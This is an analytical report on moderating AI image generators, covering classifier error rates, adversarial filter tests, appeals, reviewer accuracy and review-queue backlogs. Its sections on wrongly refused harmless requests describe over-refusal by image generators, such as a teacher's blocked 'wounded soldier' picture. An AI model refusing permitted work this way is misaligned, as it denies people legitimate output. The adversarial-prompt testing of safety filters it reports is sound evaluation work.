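A more precise classifier can shrink the review queue without reducing the number of abuse images reviewers see. In the example of the old and new tools, the queue falls from 1,000 pictures to 520, but each queue contains about 100 abuse images. Reviewers see fewer harmless pictures, such as holiday photographs, so the proportion showing abuse rises from about one in ten to one in five. Fewer people have their private photographs opened, and a company short of staff has less to review. But if the company gives each reviewer as many pictures a day as before, each will see about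 twice as much abuse.

OpenAI's guide recommends training, support and a well-being programme for reviewers, and tools that limit unnecessary exposure. It doesn't specify what those tools should do, but software can group copies of the same picture so that a reviewer opens it only once, and can add the fingerprint of a confirmed image to the company's own list. It can also show pictures small, blurred or without colour until the reviewer asks to see them in full. Managers can limit how long anyone spends on this queue and let people leave it without harming their careers.

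Some of these measures may conflict with the needs of investigators. If a reviewer confirms an image from a blurred preview, or software confirms a copy by its fingerprint, the company can't truthfully record that a person viewed the whole file. A sensible compromise might be to use previews to dismiss plainly innocent pictures, and to have one trained person fully open each file the company intends to report.

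### Should vendors publish their error rates?

François and colleagues argued for public model cards in April 2026, seven months before OpenAI published one. They say that without performance figures, safety teams set thresholds badly, assign reviewers to the wrong places, and sometimes abandon a tool because they can't tell whether it works. A team that knows its classifier is weak on certain images can add other safeguards or send more of those images to human reviewers.

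Vendors have faced little competitive pressure to publish error rates. François and colleagues count fewer than five commercial classifiers that detect new abuse images, and say that Thorn and Google supply most of those that platforms disclose using. A customer who wants error rates therefore has few other vendors to choose from.

Vendors and others in the field give several reasons for withholding figures, including that offenders could use published weaknesses to avoid detection. François and colleagues reply that offenders look for weaknesses anyway, and that a platform should use several safeguards so that defeating one isn't enough. That is a good argument for publishing overall error rates and results for different groups of children. It is a weaker argument for publishing exactly which changes to a picture lower its score, because that would help offenders more than customers.

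Companies also fear criticism and legal liability, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge. A vendor that admits to missing almost four in ten abuse images of Black children will look worse than a rival that publishes nothing, even if the rival misses more. François and colleagues call this a tragedy of first movers, because each company waits for others to publish figures that its own can be compared with. ROOST puts some gentle pressure on vendors through its review software, Coop, which shows a model card for every outside classifier and leaves the fields empty if the vendor has supplied nothing.

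The hardest obstacle is that ordinary researchers can't lawfully collect the test images. OpenAI says that American law also prevents it from checking whether its own generators can be made to produce CSAM, because a successful test would create an illegal image. François and colleagues propose that a trusted body such as NCMEC keep a secure test set and run vendors' classifiers on it, so vendors would get results without handling the images. This would also make results comparable between vendors. OpenAI's figures can't currently be compared with others because it is the only company that publishes them.

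Not everyone who praises OpenAI's card is disinterested. François, who co-wrote both articles, is the founding president of ROOST, OpenAI's partner at the launch. But she called for model cards before the launch, and the article about OpenAI's card highlights the card's worst result. Rebecca Portnoff is also leading ROOST's own research into the accuracy of CSAM detection tools.

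## How often are classifiers, second models and human reviewers wrong?

In OpenAI's own tests, its filters caught most of the forbidden images its generators produced. There is much less evidence on how often image generators refuse harmless requests, such as the history teacher's request for a picture of a wounded soldier. No image-generation company is known to have published an error rate for its human reviewers, so any estimate has to rely on small studies, appeal figures and arithmetic.

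### How OpenAI tests its filters

To test Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden images. It had an AI grader judge each resulting image ten times and used the consensus as the verdict. It then checked which of the forbidden images its filters would have stopped. It also ran the same prompts through the "thinking" mode, repeating some because that mode produced so few violations.

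| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules, according to the grader | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the prompt filter | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by the image filter | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by at least one filter | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

A user was about equally likely to receive a forbidden image in either mode, even though the filters look considerably worse in thinking mode. The filters let through 27 forbidden images out of 3,112 in instant mode (0.87%) and 58 out of 6,944 in thinking mode (0.84%). OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe pictures. It probably does this most reliably when the harm is obvious, so the remaining violations may be subtler and harder to catch.

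The recall figures depend on the grader's accuracy. If the grader wrongly passes an image with an obscure extremist symbol, that image isn't among the 685, and a filter's recall doesn't drop for missing it too. Asking the grader ten times reduces random errors but doesn't correct a mistake it makes every time.

OpenAI tested the two Images 2.5 models against Images 2.0. Unsafe images would have reached the user in 1.64% of cases with Images 2.0, 1.41% with Flare, the faster new model, and 1.09% with Sunburst, the more precise one. The drop from 1.64% to 1.09%, about a third, wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which two models had different outcomes, and there were too few of those to rule out chance.

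The figures for Images 2.0 also show why results from different cards shouldn't be compared. Its instant mode let through 0.87% of images in April, but Images 2.0 let through 1.64% as the baseline in September. The prompts, the grader or the safeguards may have changed. Comparing April's 0.87% with Sunburst's 1.09% would suggest that the new model was less safe, but in the side-by-side test Sunburst let through a smaller share of images than Images 2.0.

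The results behind these totals differ widely by category. Sunburst produced a safe picture for 90.4% of the political prompts, so the filters had little left to block. It did so for only 10.4% of the sexual prompts, and the filters had to block nearly all the rest. For violence and gore, the category that matters to the teacher, 0.64% of Sunburst's results were unsafe and would have reached the user, compared with 1.93% for both Flare and Images 2.0.

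Some categories are too small to support any conclusion. Sunburst let through no extremist images, compared with 2.56% for Images 2.0. The published percentages are consistent with a set of only 39 extremism prompts, in which 2.56% would be one image. A model that let through none of 39 could still have a true failure rate of about 7%.

OpenAI released Images 2.6 in November. According to Arab 48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), OpenAI tested it with 3,077 adversarial prompts, and 1.72% of Sunburst's results and 2.14% of Flare's were violations that the safeguards didn't stop. Those rates are higher than OpenAI reported for version 2.5 in September, but the company compared both versions in the new test and found no statistically significant difference overall.

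Images 2.6 can also make animated GIFs, which create a new kind of error. A frame with a raised fist and a frame with a lowered one may each be harmless, but the loop can show somebody being beaten. OpenAI has added controls for GIFs but says violations that involve motion are still hard to detect.

Outside researchers have published much lower scores for other companies' generators. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) also covers two image models, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. Its project page, *A Safety Report*, gives them safe rates of 52% and 40% on T2ISafety, a public set of test prompts. Nano Banana Pro tended to alter risky prompts to make the picture milder. Seedream either blocked the request or, when its filters failed, often produced highly toxic images. These percentages can't be compared with OpenAI's 99% because the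 prompts and graders were different.

### Harmless requests that the filters refuse

OpenAI's published tests of Images 2.0 and 2.5 used only adversarial prompts, so they did not measure how often the filters block harmless requests. A filter that refused every request would have had perfect recall in both tests.

In 2025, OpenAI measured how often its GPT-4o image generator wrongly refused requests. The generator scored 0.856, so it probably refused about 14 in every 100 permitted requests. The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't include such a score, so outsiders can't tell whether the later filters became more accurate or merely stricter.

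In 2025, Cheng and colleagues automatically built OVERT, the first large benchmark for wrong refusals by image generators. Its prompts sound dangerous but are harmless. They found wrong refusals in several leading models and across many kinds of content. The teacher's prompt would fit in the set, since "wounded soldier" sounds worse than the picture she wants.

Refusal rates from such a benchmark will overstate those in ordinary traffic, where most people ask for things like birthday cards and logos. The same caution applies to the share of benign edits that Google's and OpenAI's systems blocked in Yang and colleagues' tests. Such tests are still useful for comparing models or finding subjects that a filter handles badly.

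In *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024) looked for wrong refusals by testing 161 prompts on five models. The prompts described people and subjects that carry a social stigma, including illness, poverty, breastfeeding and artistic nudity. The platforms blocked 24.17% of the 805 attempts. Among the prompts about appearance, "a person with severe acne" and "an obese person" were blocked most often. DALL-E 3, used through Microsoft's Bing, blocked the most prompts and Midjourney the fewest.

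That 24.17% isn't an error rate, because some of the requests broke a platform's rules. OpenAI and Midjourney explicitly banned non-explicit nudity at the time, while Stability AI, Microsoft and Adobe did not mention it. Refusing to paint a reclining nude could therefore be correct on one platform and a false positive on another. An outside tester can show that a refusal looks unreasonable, but needs the platform's policy to tell whether the classifier made a mistake or did what the company wanted.

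Bing sometimes refused by returning a black screen, a blurred picture or fewer than the usual four images. A tester who counted only error messages would have missed these refusals, as would a platform that relied on its error logs.

One company's products may treat the same prompt differently. In *API Issue*, a developer complained that OpenAI's API, on its less restrictive setting, blocked requests that always succeeded in ChatGPT. This is a single complaint, but it suggests that reports of error rates should specify the product and setting as well as the model.

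### What a 1% false-positive rate does to a review queue

Suppose a platform receives 1 million requests, of which 5,000 (0.5%) break the rules and 995,000 are permitted. Its classifier catches 96% of the violations, close to the recall for Images 2.0 in instant mode, and wrongly flags 1% of the permitted requests. The 1% is invented because OpenAI doesn't publish the real number.

The classifier correctly flags 4,800 requests and wrongly flags 9,950. Its precision is therefore 4,800 out of 14,750, or about 33%. If the platform refuses every request the classifier flags, about two of every three refusals are mistakes, even though the classifier correctly passes 99% of permitted requests.

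The result depends heavily on the figure that OpenAI leaves out.

| False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,800 | 995 | 83% |
| 1% | 4,800 | 9,950 | 33% |
| 5% | 4,800 | 49,750 | 9% |

All three classifiers would score the same on a test that contained only violations. A company could afford to have people check every flag from the first classifier, but would need more than nine times as many reviewers to do the same with the last.

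CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026) puts the output of OpenAI's image tools at about 4 billion images a week. If filters wrongly refused 1% of that many requests, they would make about 40 million wrong refusals a week, or 4 million at a rate of 0.1%.

Adding filters makes this worse if each can block a request by itself, as OpenAI's can. The second filter raised recall in the Images 2.0 test from 87.3% to 96.1%. But if two filters each wrongly stop 1% of permitted requests, and rarely the same ones, together they stop almost 2%. OpenAI's test didn't measure how many more permitted requests the second filter stopped.

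A single percentage for a classifier can mislead, because the classifier may be much more accurate on some rules than on others. OpenAI reports that its moderation model for developers scored 0.875 for violence and, on the same measure, 0.950 for sexual text but only 0.637 for threatening harassment. The model scored 0.822 for graphic violence, the category suspected in the teacher's case. OpenAI measured these scores on text in 2024, so they are at best a rough guide to how the model handles pictures.

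### What appeals can tell a platform

A company that doesn't test its filters on harmless requests may look at appeals instead. The best appeal figures come from Adobe, although they concern hosted content in the EU, not image generation. On appeal, Adobe reversed 611 decisions on Behance and upheld 246, a reversal rate of 71%. On Adobe Stock, where contributors sell pictures, it reversed 34 and upheld 83, or 29%.

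Most people never appealed, so the 71% figure does not mean that 71% of Behance's decisions were mistakes. The table compares the reversals with all the action Adobe took on its own initiative.

| Service | Actions | Decided appeals | Reversed | Reversal rate | Reversals as a share of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behance | 56,660 | 857 | 611 | 71% | 1.1% |
| Adobe Stock | 925,550 | 117 | 34 | 29% | Less than 0.01% |
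| InDesign | 77 | 23 | 23 | 100% | 30% |

The last column gives a minimum error rate, provided that the appeals concern the actions in the table and Adobe was right to reverse them. Behance's minimum is 1.1%, but its true error rate is unknown because roughly 55,800 actions had no decided appeal. More than 90% of Behance's actions concerned fraud or phishing. A scammer who loses a fake page will probably just make another one, and has much less reason to appeal than an artist who loses a portfolio.

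The InDesign sample is small but more informative. Software made all 77 removals, all for fraud or phishing, and Adobe reversed all 23 that users appealed, so at least 29% of the removals seem to have been mistakes. Adobe lists no automated removals for Stock, where a team reviews submissions, and Stock has the lowest reversal rate of the three. The human reviewers may be making better decisions, but the difference could also come from the kind of content or from which users appeal.

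A platform can have a low reversal rate and still make far more mistakes than another. Imagine two platforms that each refuse 10,000 requests:

- The first is wrong 500 times. Appealing is tedious, so only 100 of those users do it, along with 19 whose requests really did break the rules. The reversal rate is 84%.
- The second is wrong 3,000 times. Appealing takes one click, so 600 of those users do it, along with 1,400 whose requests broke the rules. The reversal rate is 30%.

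The second platform makes six times as many mistakes and has the better-looking rate.

A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was careless. If D-ID's software blocks a portrait of a famous general and the customer then produces a licence, the company can rightly lift the block, even though it was reasonable given the information the software had. People who handle appeals can also make mistakes or give in to the most persistent users.

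The only appeal figure for an image generator comes from Clavata, which sells moderation software. Its post *From 80% Appeal Approval to Confident Moderation* (2025) claims that Weights.com, an image-generation platform, approved 80% of appeals when it used another company's moderation software, before switching to Clavata's. The post doesn't give the number of appeals, so the figure could be based on very few cases. It also doesn't name the previous supplier or quote anyone at Weights.

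Clavata adds that the approval rate then fell steadily, but doesn't give the new rate, and that Weights can now switch off appeals for some kinds of violation. That would save staff time, but the platform would lose a source of information about its mistakes. If Weights switched off appeals about gore, a teacher it wrongly refused could not appeal, and Weights would no longer have an approval rate for gore.

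### How accurate are human reviewers?

Human reviewers can remove many of a classifier's false positives, but they also release some violations that the classifier caught. In the earlier example, the classifier's 14,750 flags included 4,800 violations and 9,950 permitted requests. If reviewers had the error rates used to set the thresholds, which are also invented, they would miss 10% of violations and wrongly block 5% of permitted requests. They would cut the wrong refusals from 9,950 to about 500, but they would also release 480 violations, lowering the whole system's recall from 96% to about 86%.

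Error rates are difficult to measure because somebody has to know the right answer. Researchers often measure agreement between reviewers instead. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* reports a kappa of 0.786 for two people who labelled 400 images. If about half of the images were unsafe, the two agreed on roughly 357 and disagreed on 43.

The two people settled those 43 cases by discussion, so at least one of them changed their label in each case. If they changed their labels equally often, each person's initial labels matched the final ones about 95% of the time. The best automatic classifier matched the final labels 89.2% of the time, so it made about twice as many mistakes. But this comparison favours the two people, because they chose the final labels.

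Agreement also depends on the question. In the study of Bluesky's moderation rules, annotators agreed far more often about sexual content than about rudeness. A platform that reported only an average agreement rate would hide which rule its reviewers can't apply consistently.

Raw agreement can be misleading when violations are rare. Suppose two reviewers look at 1,000 pictures and each flags ten as violations, but only five of the pictures are the same. They agree on 990 pictures, or 99%, but 985 of those are pictures they both passed. They agree on only a third of the 15 pictures that either reviewer flagged. Their kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, is only about 0.49.

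Two reviewers can also agree and both be wrong. If the team's training left out the exception for educational pictures, every reviewer will block the teacher's picture of a soldier. They would agree perfectly, yet their error rate for such pictures would be 100%. To find these errors, the platform needs labels from someone outside the team, ideally whoever wrote the policy. Conversely, if the policy doesn't cover amputations, two careful reviewers may disagree about a picture of one without either breaking an instruction.

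#### When the reviewer can see the score

A reviewer who sees that the software is 95% sure may look for reasons to agree with it. Researchers call this automation bias. There are no public figures on how strong it is among reviewers at image-generation companies.

If reviewers accept the software's flag without really checking it in 30% of cases, and judge the rest as accurately as before, they block about 3,330 of the 9,950 permitted requests in the queue instead of 500. They also release fewer violations, about 340 instead of 480. Deference still undoes a good part of the benefit that reviewers were supposed to bring, and the teacher is among the people it harms.

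It would also make the classifier look better than it is. In this example the reviewers confirm 53% of the flags, but only 33% are correct. A company that treated its reviewers' decisions as the correct answers would publish a precision of 53%.

Reviewers confirmed 72% of flags in a trial of OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse images. The trial used production images, according to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*. The classifier's risk scores help reviewers decide which images to examine first, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. The 72% figure warrants some caution because, if the reviewers in the trial knew that an image had scored highly, the score may have led them to confirm some of the flags. This effect is probably small for clear-cut images,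 but would be larger where a person's age is hard to judge.

A platform can measure how much reviewers defer to a score by hiding it from them in a random half of cases. If they wrongly block 5% of permitted pictures without the score and 15% with it, showing the score is causing the difference.

#### When the reviewer is in a hurry

The reviewer in the earlier example took 55 seconds to approve the teacher's request. With 15 seconds, the same person might see the word "wounded" and miss the earlier message about a lesson plan. No image-generation company has published figures on how review time affects errors either, and a platform can't reliably measure this by just comparing its fast decisions with its slow ones. Reviewers decide easy cases quickly, so the fast decisions may well contain fewer errors even if hurrying causes more mistakes.

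A fairer test would give reviewers similar cases with randomly assigned time limits, then have a specialist label the cases without knowing which limit applied. Even if reviewers wrongly blocked 25 of 500 permitted pictures, the true error rate could be from about 3% to 7%.

### Does a second model catch the first one's mistakes?

A platform can have a second AI model check the teacher's request before paying a person to review it. This helps more if the second model is accurate and makes different mistakes from the first.

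OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that could do this job and that anyone can download and run. A developer supplies a written policy and some text, and the model returns a decision with its reasoning. OpenAI recommends them for nuanced subjects and for cases where accurate labels matter more than speed, which fits the review band fairly well. The teacher's platform could state in the policy that injuries are acceptable in material for a history lesson, and could change that sentence later without retraining the model. The models work only on text, so they could review her prompt but not the finished picture.

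OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* compares the gpt-oss-safeguard models with other models on two sets of text. The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number.

| Model | ToxicChat | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 79.9% | 82.9% |
| OpenAI's internal safety reasoner | 81.3% | 82.8% |
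| gpt-5-thinking | 81.0% | 79.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the safety training | 76.7% | 80.4% |

The smaller safeguard model did at least as well as the larger one, so a platform might not need the more expensive version. The general-purpose gpt-5-thinking scored about three points lower on OpenAI's set and slightly higher on ToxicChat.

If a model with an F1 score of 82.9% has equal precision and recall, it misses about 17 of every 100 violations, and about 17 of every 100 items it flags are harmless. The same score could come from a recall of 95% and a precision of about 73%, which would be much worse for the teacher. Both test sets include easy examples, but a second reviewer receives only cases that the first model found difficult, so it will probably do worse than the scores in the table.

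The second model may be less accurate than the first. OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A platform that has such a classifier for gore could make its decisions worse by letting gpt-oss-safeguard overrule it.

The written reasoning helps a developer see which part of the policy the model applied, but a clear explanation can accompany a wrong decision. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, the models derive from an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding consistent judgments. Consistent judgments can still be wrong, as when human reviewers share the same mistaken training.

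#### Testing whether the errors are independent

Two models' errors are independent if a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. OpenAI's test of Images 2.0 contains enough detail to check this for its prompt and image filters, although OpenAI doesn't do so.

In instant mode, the prompt filter missed 22.8% of violations and the image filter missed 12.7%. If those errors were independent, the filters would both miss about 2.9% of violations (22.8% × 12.7%), or 20 of the 685 images. They actually both missed 27. The image filter missed 17% of the violations that the prompt filter had missed, compared with 11% of those it had caught, a difference that is borderline statistically significant. In thinking mode, the same calculation gives 56 joint misses, and there were 58.

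These filters therefore fail almost independently, which helps OpenAI's arrangement. One works from the prompt, while the other also has the image, an advantage that a second model often lacks. Two models that examine the same blurred photograph are more likely to make the same mistake, especially if they were trained on the same labels. Testing one pair of filters on adversarial prompts can't show whether they share false positives. For example, both might wrongly flag a harmless prompt that contains the word "wounded".

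Shared false positives matter a great deal when the second model is meant to clear wrongly flagged requests like the teacher's. Suppose it wrongly flags 10% of all harmless requests. It would leave about 1,000 of the 9,950 wrong flags in the earlier example if its errors were independent of the first model's, but nearly 5,000 if it repeated half of the first model's mistakes.

The platform also has to decide what to do when the models disagree. OpenAI blocks an image if either filter flags it, which stops 96.1% of violations in instant mode. If it blocked only images that both filters flagged, the teacher would have a better chance of getting her picture, but the filters would have stopped 469 of the 685 violations in instant mode (68%) and 173 of 464 in thinking mode (37%). Sending disagreements to a human reviewer would avoid having to block or allow all of them. The instant-mode test produced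 189 disagreements among the violations, and the number among harmless requests is unknown.

If people reviewed only the cases on which the two models disagree, they would miss those that both models confidently get wrong. To find these mistakes, the platform must have people label a random sample of the cases on which the models agreed, without showing them either model's output.

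## How long do cases wait, and when does a backlog form?

A backlog forms when cases arrive faster than reviewers can decide them. Suppose a platform receives 1 million requests a day and 0.5% of them score inside the review band, so reviewers get 5,000 cases a day. A reviewer who spends six hours a day on cases and a minute on each can decide 360, so a team of 14 can decide 5,040.

If one of the 14 reviewers is off sick, the others can decide only 4,680 cases a day, and the backlog grows by 320 a day. After five days, 1,600 cases are waiting. When the colleague returns, the team can decide 40 more cases a day than arrive, so it needs 40 days to catch up. With a fifteenth reviewer, it would need four days.

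Widening the review band makes the backlog grow faster. If 0.7% of requests fall inside the band, 7,000 cases arrive each day and the backlog grows by 1,960 a day, even with all 14 reviewers present. The platform would need 20 reviewers to keep up. The number of cases can also rise when the thresholds stay the same, for example if a new version of the classifier gives more harmless requests a middling score, or if a popular war film leads thousands of people to request battlefield pictures.

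### Little's law

According to Little's law, the average backlog of waiting cases over a long period equals the rate at which cases arrive multiplied by their average wait.

The history teacher waited about seven and a half minutes for a reviewer to open her request for a picture of a wounded soldier. At 5,000 cases a day, about 3.5 arrive every minute. If her wait was typical, about 26 cases are waiting at any moment. By the same calculation, a steady backlog of 1,600 cases would mean an average wait of nearly eight hours.

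The law holds whatever order the reviewers work in. If all cases take about equally long to review, putting some of them first can't shorten the average wait, because the time some users save is added to other users' waits.

Little's law also shows why daily totals can mislead. Suppose requests arrive evenly around the clock, but all 14 reviewers work from nine to five. About 3,300 cases pile up overnight, so a teacher who asks for a picture in the evening gets her answer the next day. The team clears the backlog just before going home, so it finishes as many cases as arrive each day. But the average backlog is still about 1,660 cases, and the average wait is about eight hours.

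### Why waits get long before the team runs out of time

Even a team that covers the whole day evenly needs spare capacity. With 5,000 cases a day, a team of 14 reviewers spends 99.2% of its available time on cases. This share is called utilisation.

Requests arrive at irregular intervals, and reviewers can't work ahead during quiet periods. If 20 requests arrive together, the team has to clear them in the time left over from the normal flow. For the team of 14, that is enough for fewer than two extra cases an hour.

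The average wait before a review starts is roughly ρ/(μ − λ), where λ is the number of cases arriving per minute, μ is the number the team can decide per minute and ρ is utilisation (λ/μ). This standard formula assumes that arrivals and review times vary randomly, and it treats the team as one very fast reviewer.

| Reviewers | Utilisation | Average wait for 5,000 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 99.2% | 36 minutes |
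| 15 | 92.6% | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 16 | 86.8% | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 18 | 77.2% | 45 seconds |

Adding a fifteenth reviewer cuts the wait by more than 90%, even though 14 could already handle the average load. A manager who looked only at utilisation might conclude that a team of 15 was overstaffed.

### Facebook's queue simulator

The best published example of this effect comes from social media. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook built to test changes to its human review system. In one test, Facebook simulated giving reviewers in Texas a second queue of cases. Their work rose from 1,601 hours to 1,653 of the 1,660 available, which raised utilisation from 96.4% to 99.6%. The average time from a case's arrival to its decision rose from 189 seconds to 1,343 (about 22 minutes).

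At Facebook, a case arises when a user reports something, a classifier flags it, or the system creates new cases from an existing one, as when somebody reports a whole page and reviewers need to look at its individual posts. Two users who report the same post create two cases. An image generator could also end up with duplicate cases if the teacher gets no answer and sends her request again. Merging them would save a reviewer from deciding the same request twice.

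The system sorts cases into queues by features such as language, region and suspected violation. When a reviewer becomes free, the system selects a group of queues, then a queue that matches the reviewer's skills, then the highest-priority case in that queue. The reviewer can clear the content, act against it or pass the case to someone else. If nobody available speaks the right language, the case moves to another queue.

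QUEST replays this process using historical data on when cases arrived, how long reviewers spent on them, when reviewers logged in and out, and how many people viewed each post over time. To simulate a surge before an election, for example, the researchers can resample past cases to create a larger workload. They needed a simulation because standard queueing formulas assume steady arrivals and enough staff, and Facebook had neither. An ordinary experiment wouldn't have worked well either, because reviewers serve several queues and a change to one affects the others.

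Reviewers' actual working time was one of the harder inputs to measure. The researchers estimated inactive time from signs such as a lack of mouse or keyboard activity. The staffing example above is also uncertain because its 360 cases a day depend on six productive hours, which a manager might overestimate.

It is unknown how well QUEST predicted real waits, because Makhijani and colleagues compare simulated scenarios with each other but do not compare a predicted wait with the actual wait after Facebook made the change. They also obscured the vertical scales of their graphs to protect company information. The sevenfold increase is therefore a simulated result, though it agrees with what queueing theory predicts for a team that is almost fully occupied.

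### Letting the review band change with the queue

A platform can avoid some backlogs by sending fewer cases to people when the queue is long. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) gives a rule for doing this on social networks. It cites 2023 figures of 60 billion Facebook posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about 4 million posts per reviewer a month, so most posts will never reach a person.

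In their model, software immediately keeps or removes each new post and also decides whether to send it for review. If a reviewer disagrees, the platform reverses the decision. For an image generator, the closest equivalent is to withhold the teacher's picture at first and release it if a reviewer approves.

The platform can lose in three ways:

- **Idiosyncrasy loss** occurs when nobody reviews a post. The software may know that 20% of posts of a certain type are harmful, but not which ones, so any single decision for the whole type will be wrong for some of them.
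- **Delay loss** occurs when a post is waiting for review and the software's decision about it is wrong. It grows with the queue.
- **Classification loss** occurs when the software makes the worse choice for a whole type of post, because people have reviewed too few examples for it to learn which choice is better.

A fixed review band sends the same kinds of cases to people whether two reviewers are working or nine. The queue grows and delay loss rises when there are only two, while nine may have time to review cases just outside the band that the software instead decides alone, sometimes wrongly. Lykouris and Weng also point out that two types of post can have the same average harm but differ in how much the harm varies from post to post, so a band based only on the average may send reviewers the wrong posts.

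Their rule is called BACID. It sends a post to a person only if the mistake that a review might prevent is costly enough to justify making the queue longer. In symbols, the platform admits a post for review if

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

r is the expected loss per period if the software makes its better choice without human review, ℓ is the number of periods for which people will view the post, and Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The weight β is 1/√(K × ℓ_max), where K is the number of types and ℓ_max is the longest time that any type stays in view.

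Suppose there are four types and the longest viewing time is 100 periods, so β is 0.05. Pictures of wounds have an r of 2 and swimwear pictures an r of 0.4, and both stay in view for 100 periods. The platform sends a new wound picture to review if no more than ten wound pictures are waiting, and a new swimwear picture if no more than two swimwear pictures are. Otherwise the software's decision stands. When a reviewer becomes free, the system multiplies each type's queue length by how quickly reviewers handle that type, and takes the oldest post from the type with the highest result.

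Lykouris and Weng measure BACID by its average regret, the extra loss per period compared with an idealised plan that has the same reviewers but avoids most delays. They prove that this regret is at most a constant times w√(K × ℓ_max) + K, where w is the length of the time window within which the idealised plan can shift its review work. With a fixed rule, regret can grow in proportion to ℓ_max. If posts stay in view four times as long, the worst-case regret under a fixed rule is about four times as large, while the bound on BACID's regret roughly doubles. In some settings, no rule of a broad class can keep its regret below √ℓ_max/6, so there is little room to improve on BACID's growth rate.

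One simulation tested BACID with staffing that alternated between nine reviewers for 4,000 periods and two for the next 1,000. Even nine reviewers could review only about three-quarters of the posts that arrived. BACID's regret stayed close to zero. Five rules that ignored how many posts were waiting did much worse, including one that took account of staffing levels and arrival rates.

These results assume that the software already has an accurate estimate of how harmful each type of post tends to be. When it doesn't, classification loss becomes important. In another simulation, half of the text posts and 95% of the videos were harmful. Under a simple learning version of the rule, the text queue was always longer, so no videos were reviewed and the software never learned to remove them. Lykouris and Weng solved this by reserving one place at the front of the queue for a type of post on which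 the software has too little data.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, apply a similar idea to language models that can pass doubtful questions to experts. Their best policy passes on a question if the expected loss from a wrong answer exceeds the burden of review, including the delay that one more case causes for later ones. The threshold therefore changes with the backlog, and when the queue is full, the model's answer stands. In a test on medical questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when experts finished each question before the next arrived, but it made a large difference once they fell behind.

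Under such a policy, the teacher might get her picture on a quiet morning and a refusal for the same prompt on a busy afternoon, because her request was worth reviewing at a review cost of 1 but not at 3. That may be an efficient use of reviewers, but it would look arbitrary to her unless she was told that no reviewer was available.

Both studies assume that reviewers never make mistakes, so a platform whose reviewers do should probably send fewer cases to the queue than these rules suggest. Lykouris and Weng's rule also requires the platform to know how long a post will stay in view. A request to an image generator has a similar lifetime, since the teacher can't use a picture that arrives after the lesson, but the platform usually won't know when the lesson is.

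### What companies report about waiting times

No image generator documents holding ordinary doubtful requests for a person to review, so no waiting times for such holds are public. Synthesia holds some videos and advises contacting support after 24 hours, but the 24 hours is not a measured waiting time. Most published times are for appeals and complaints about hosted content.

Adobe reports that the median EU appeal in 2025 took 13 hours on Behance and 348 hours (14.5 days) on Adobe Stock. Appeals took longer on Stock even though it received far fewer of them, 117 compared with 1,275 on Behance. If the average wait on Stock was close to the median, Little's law implies that only about five appeals were open at a time. A two-week wait can therefore occur without a large backlog, for example when appeals have low priority or when staff are waiting for a contributor to send documents.

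Adobe's staff can act much faster on other Stock cases. When someone in the EU reported suspected illegal content there, the median time to act was 33 hours. On Behance it was 12 hours, about the same as the 13-hour median for appeals. These medians don't show how long the slowest cases took, and 418 of the Behance appeals have no listed outcome. If the 13-hour median covers only decided appeals, the typical wait may have been longer.

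Microsoft's *Bing Transparency Report* (2025) says that from January to June 2025, Microsoft temporarily or permanently restricted access to its image generator, Image Creator, in 8,253 instances after users tried to bypass its safety systems. Microsoft received 3,711 appeals worldwide, though one person could appeal several times. These appeals concerned suspensions, so the teacher's single refused prompt wouldn't be among them.

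That is about 20 appeals a day. Even if each took 15 minutes, one person could handle them in about five hours. A long wait would therefore probably reflect Microsoft's priorities more than the workload, but the company doesn't report waiting times or a backlog for appeals. It does report a median of about 102 hours to resolve government orders about illegal content on Bing. In a newer Microsoft report, the same kind of suspension also applies to Bing Video Creator.

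OpenAI publishes its median times in spreadsheets that cover services including ChatGPT and the video generator Sora 1. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how to read them. A time of "0 hours" means that OpenAI took between one and 30 minutes. For a broad category, OpenAI gives the median of the subcategories' medians, without weighting them by the number of reports in each.

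Reporting the median of the subcategory medians can hide a backlog. Suppose a category has three subcategories. Two receive ten reports each, with median times of one and two hours, and the third receives 1,000 reports with a median of 60 hours. The published figure for the category would be two hours, although the typical report took about 60. The subcategory figures give a better picture of how long people wait.

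User reports cannot replace such figures. One Reddit user described waiting five months to recover an OpenAI account, but that user was contesting action against the account, and nobody has verified the story.

### What can a platform do when the queue is full?

If the team of 14 gets 7,000 cases a day and the platform does nothing, 13,720 cases are waiting after a week, and a new one waits almost three days. Most people will have given up by then, so the platform has in effect refused them without saying so. Reviewers will also spend time on pictures nobody wants any more. Showing users the expected wait and letting them cancel would avoid some of that.

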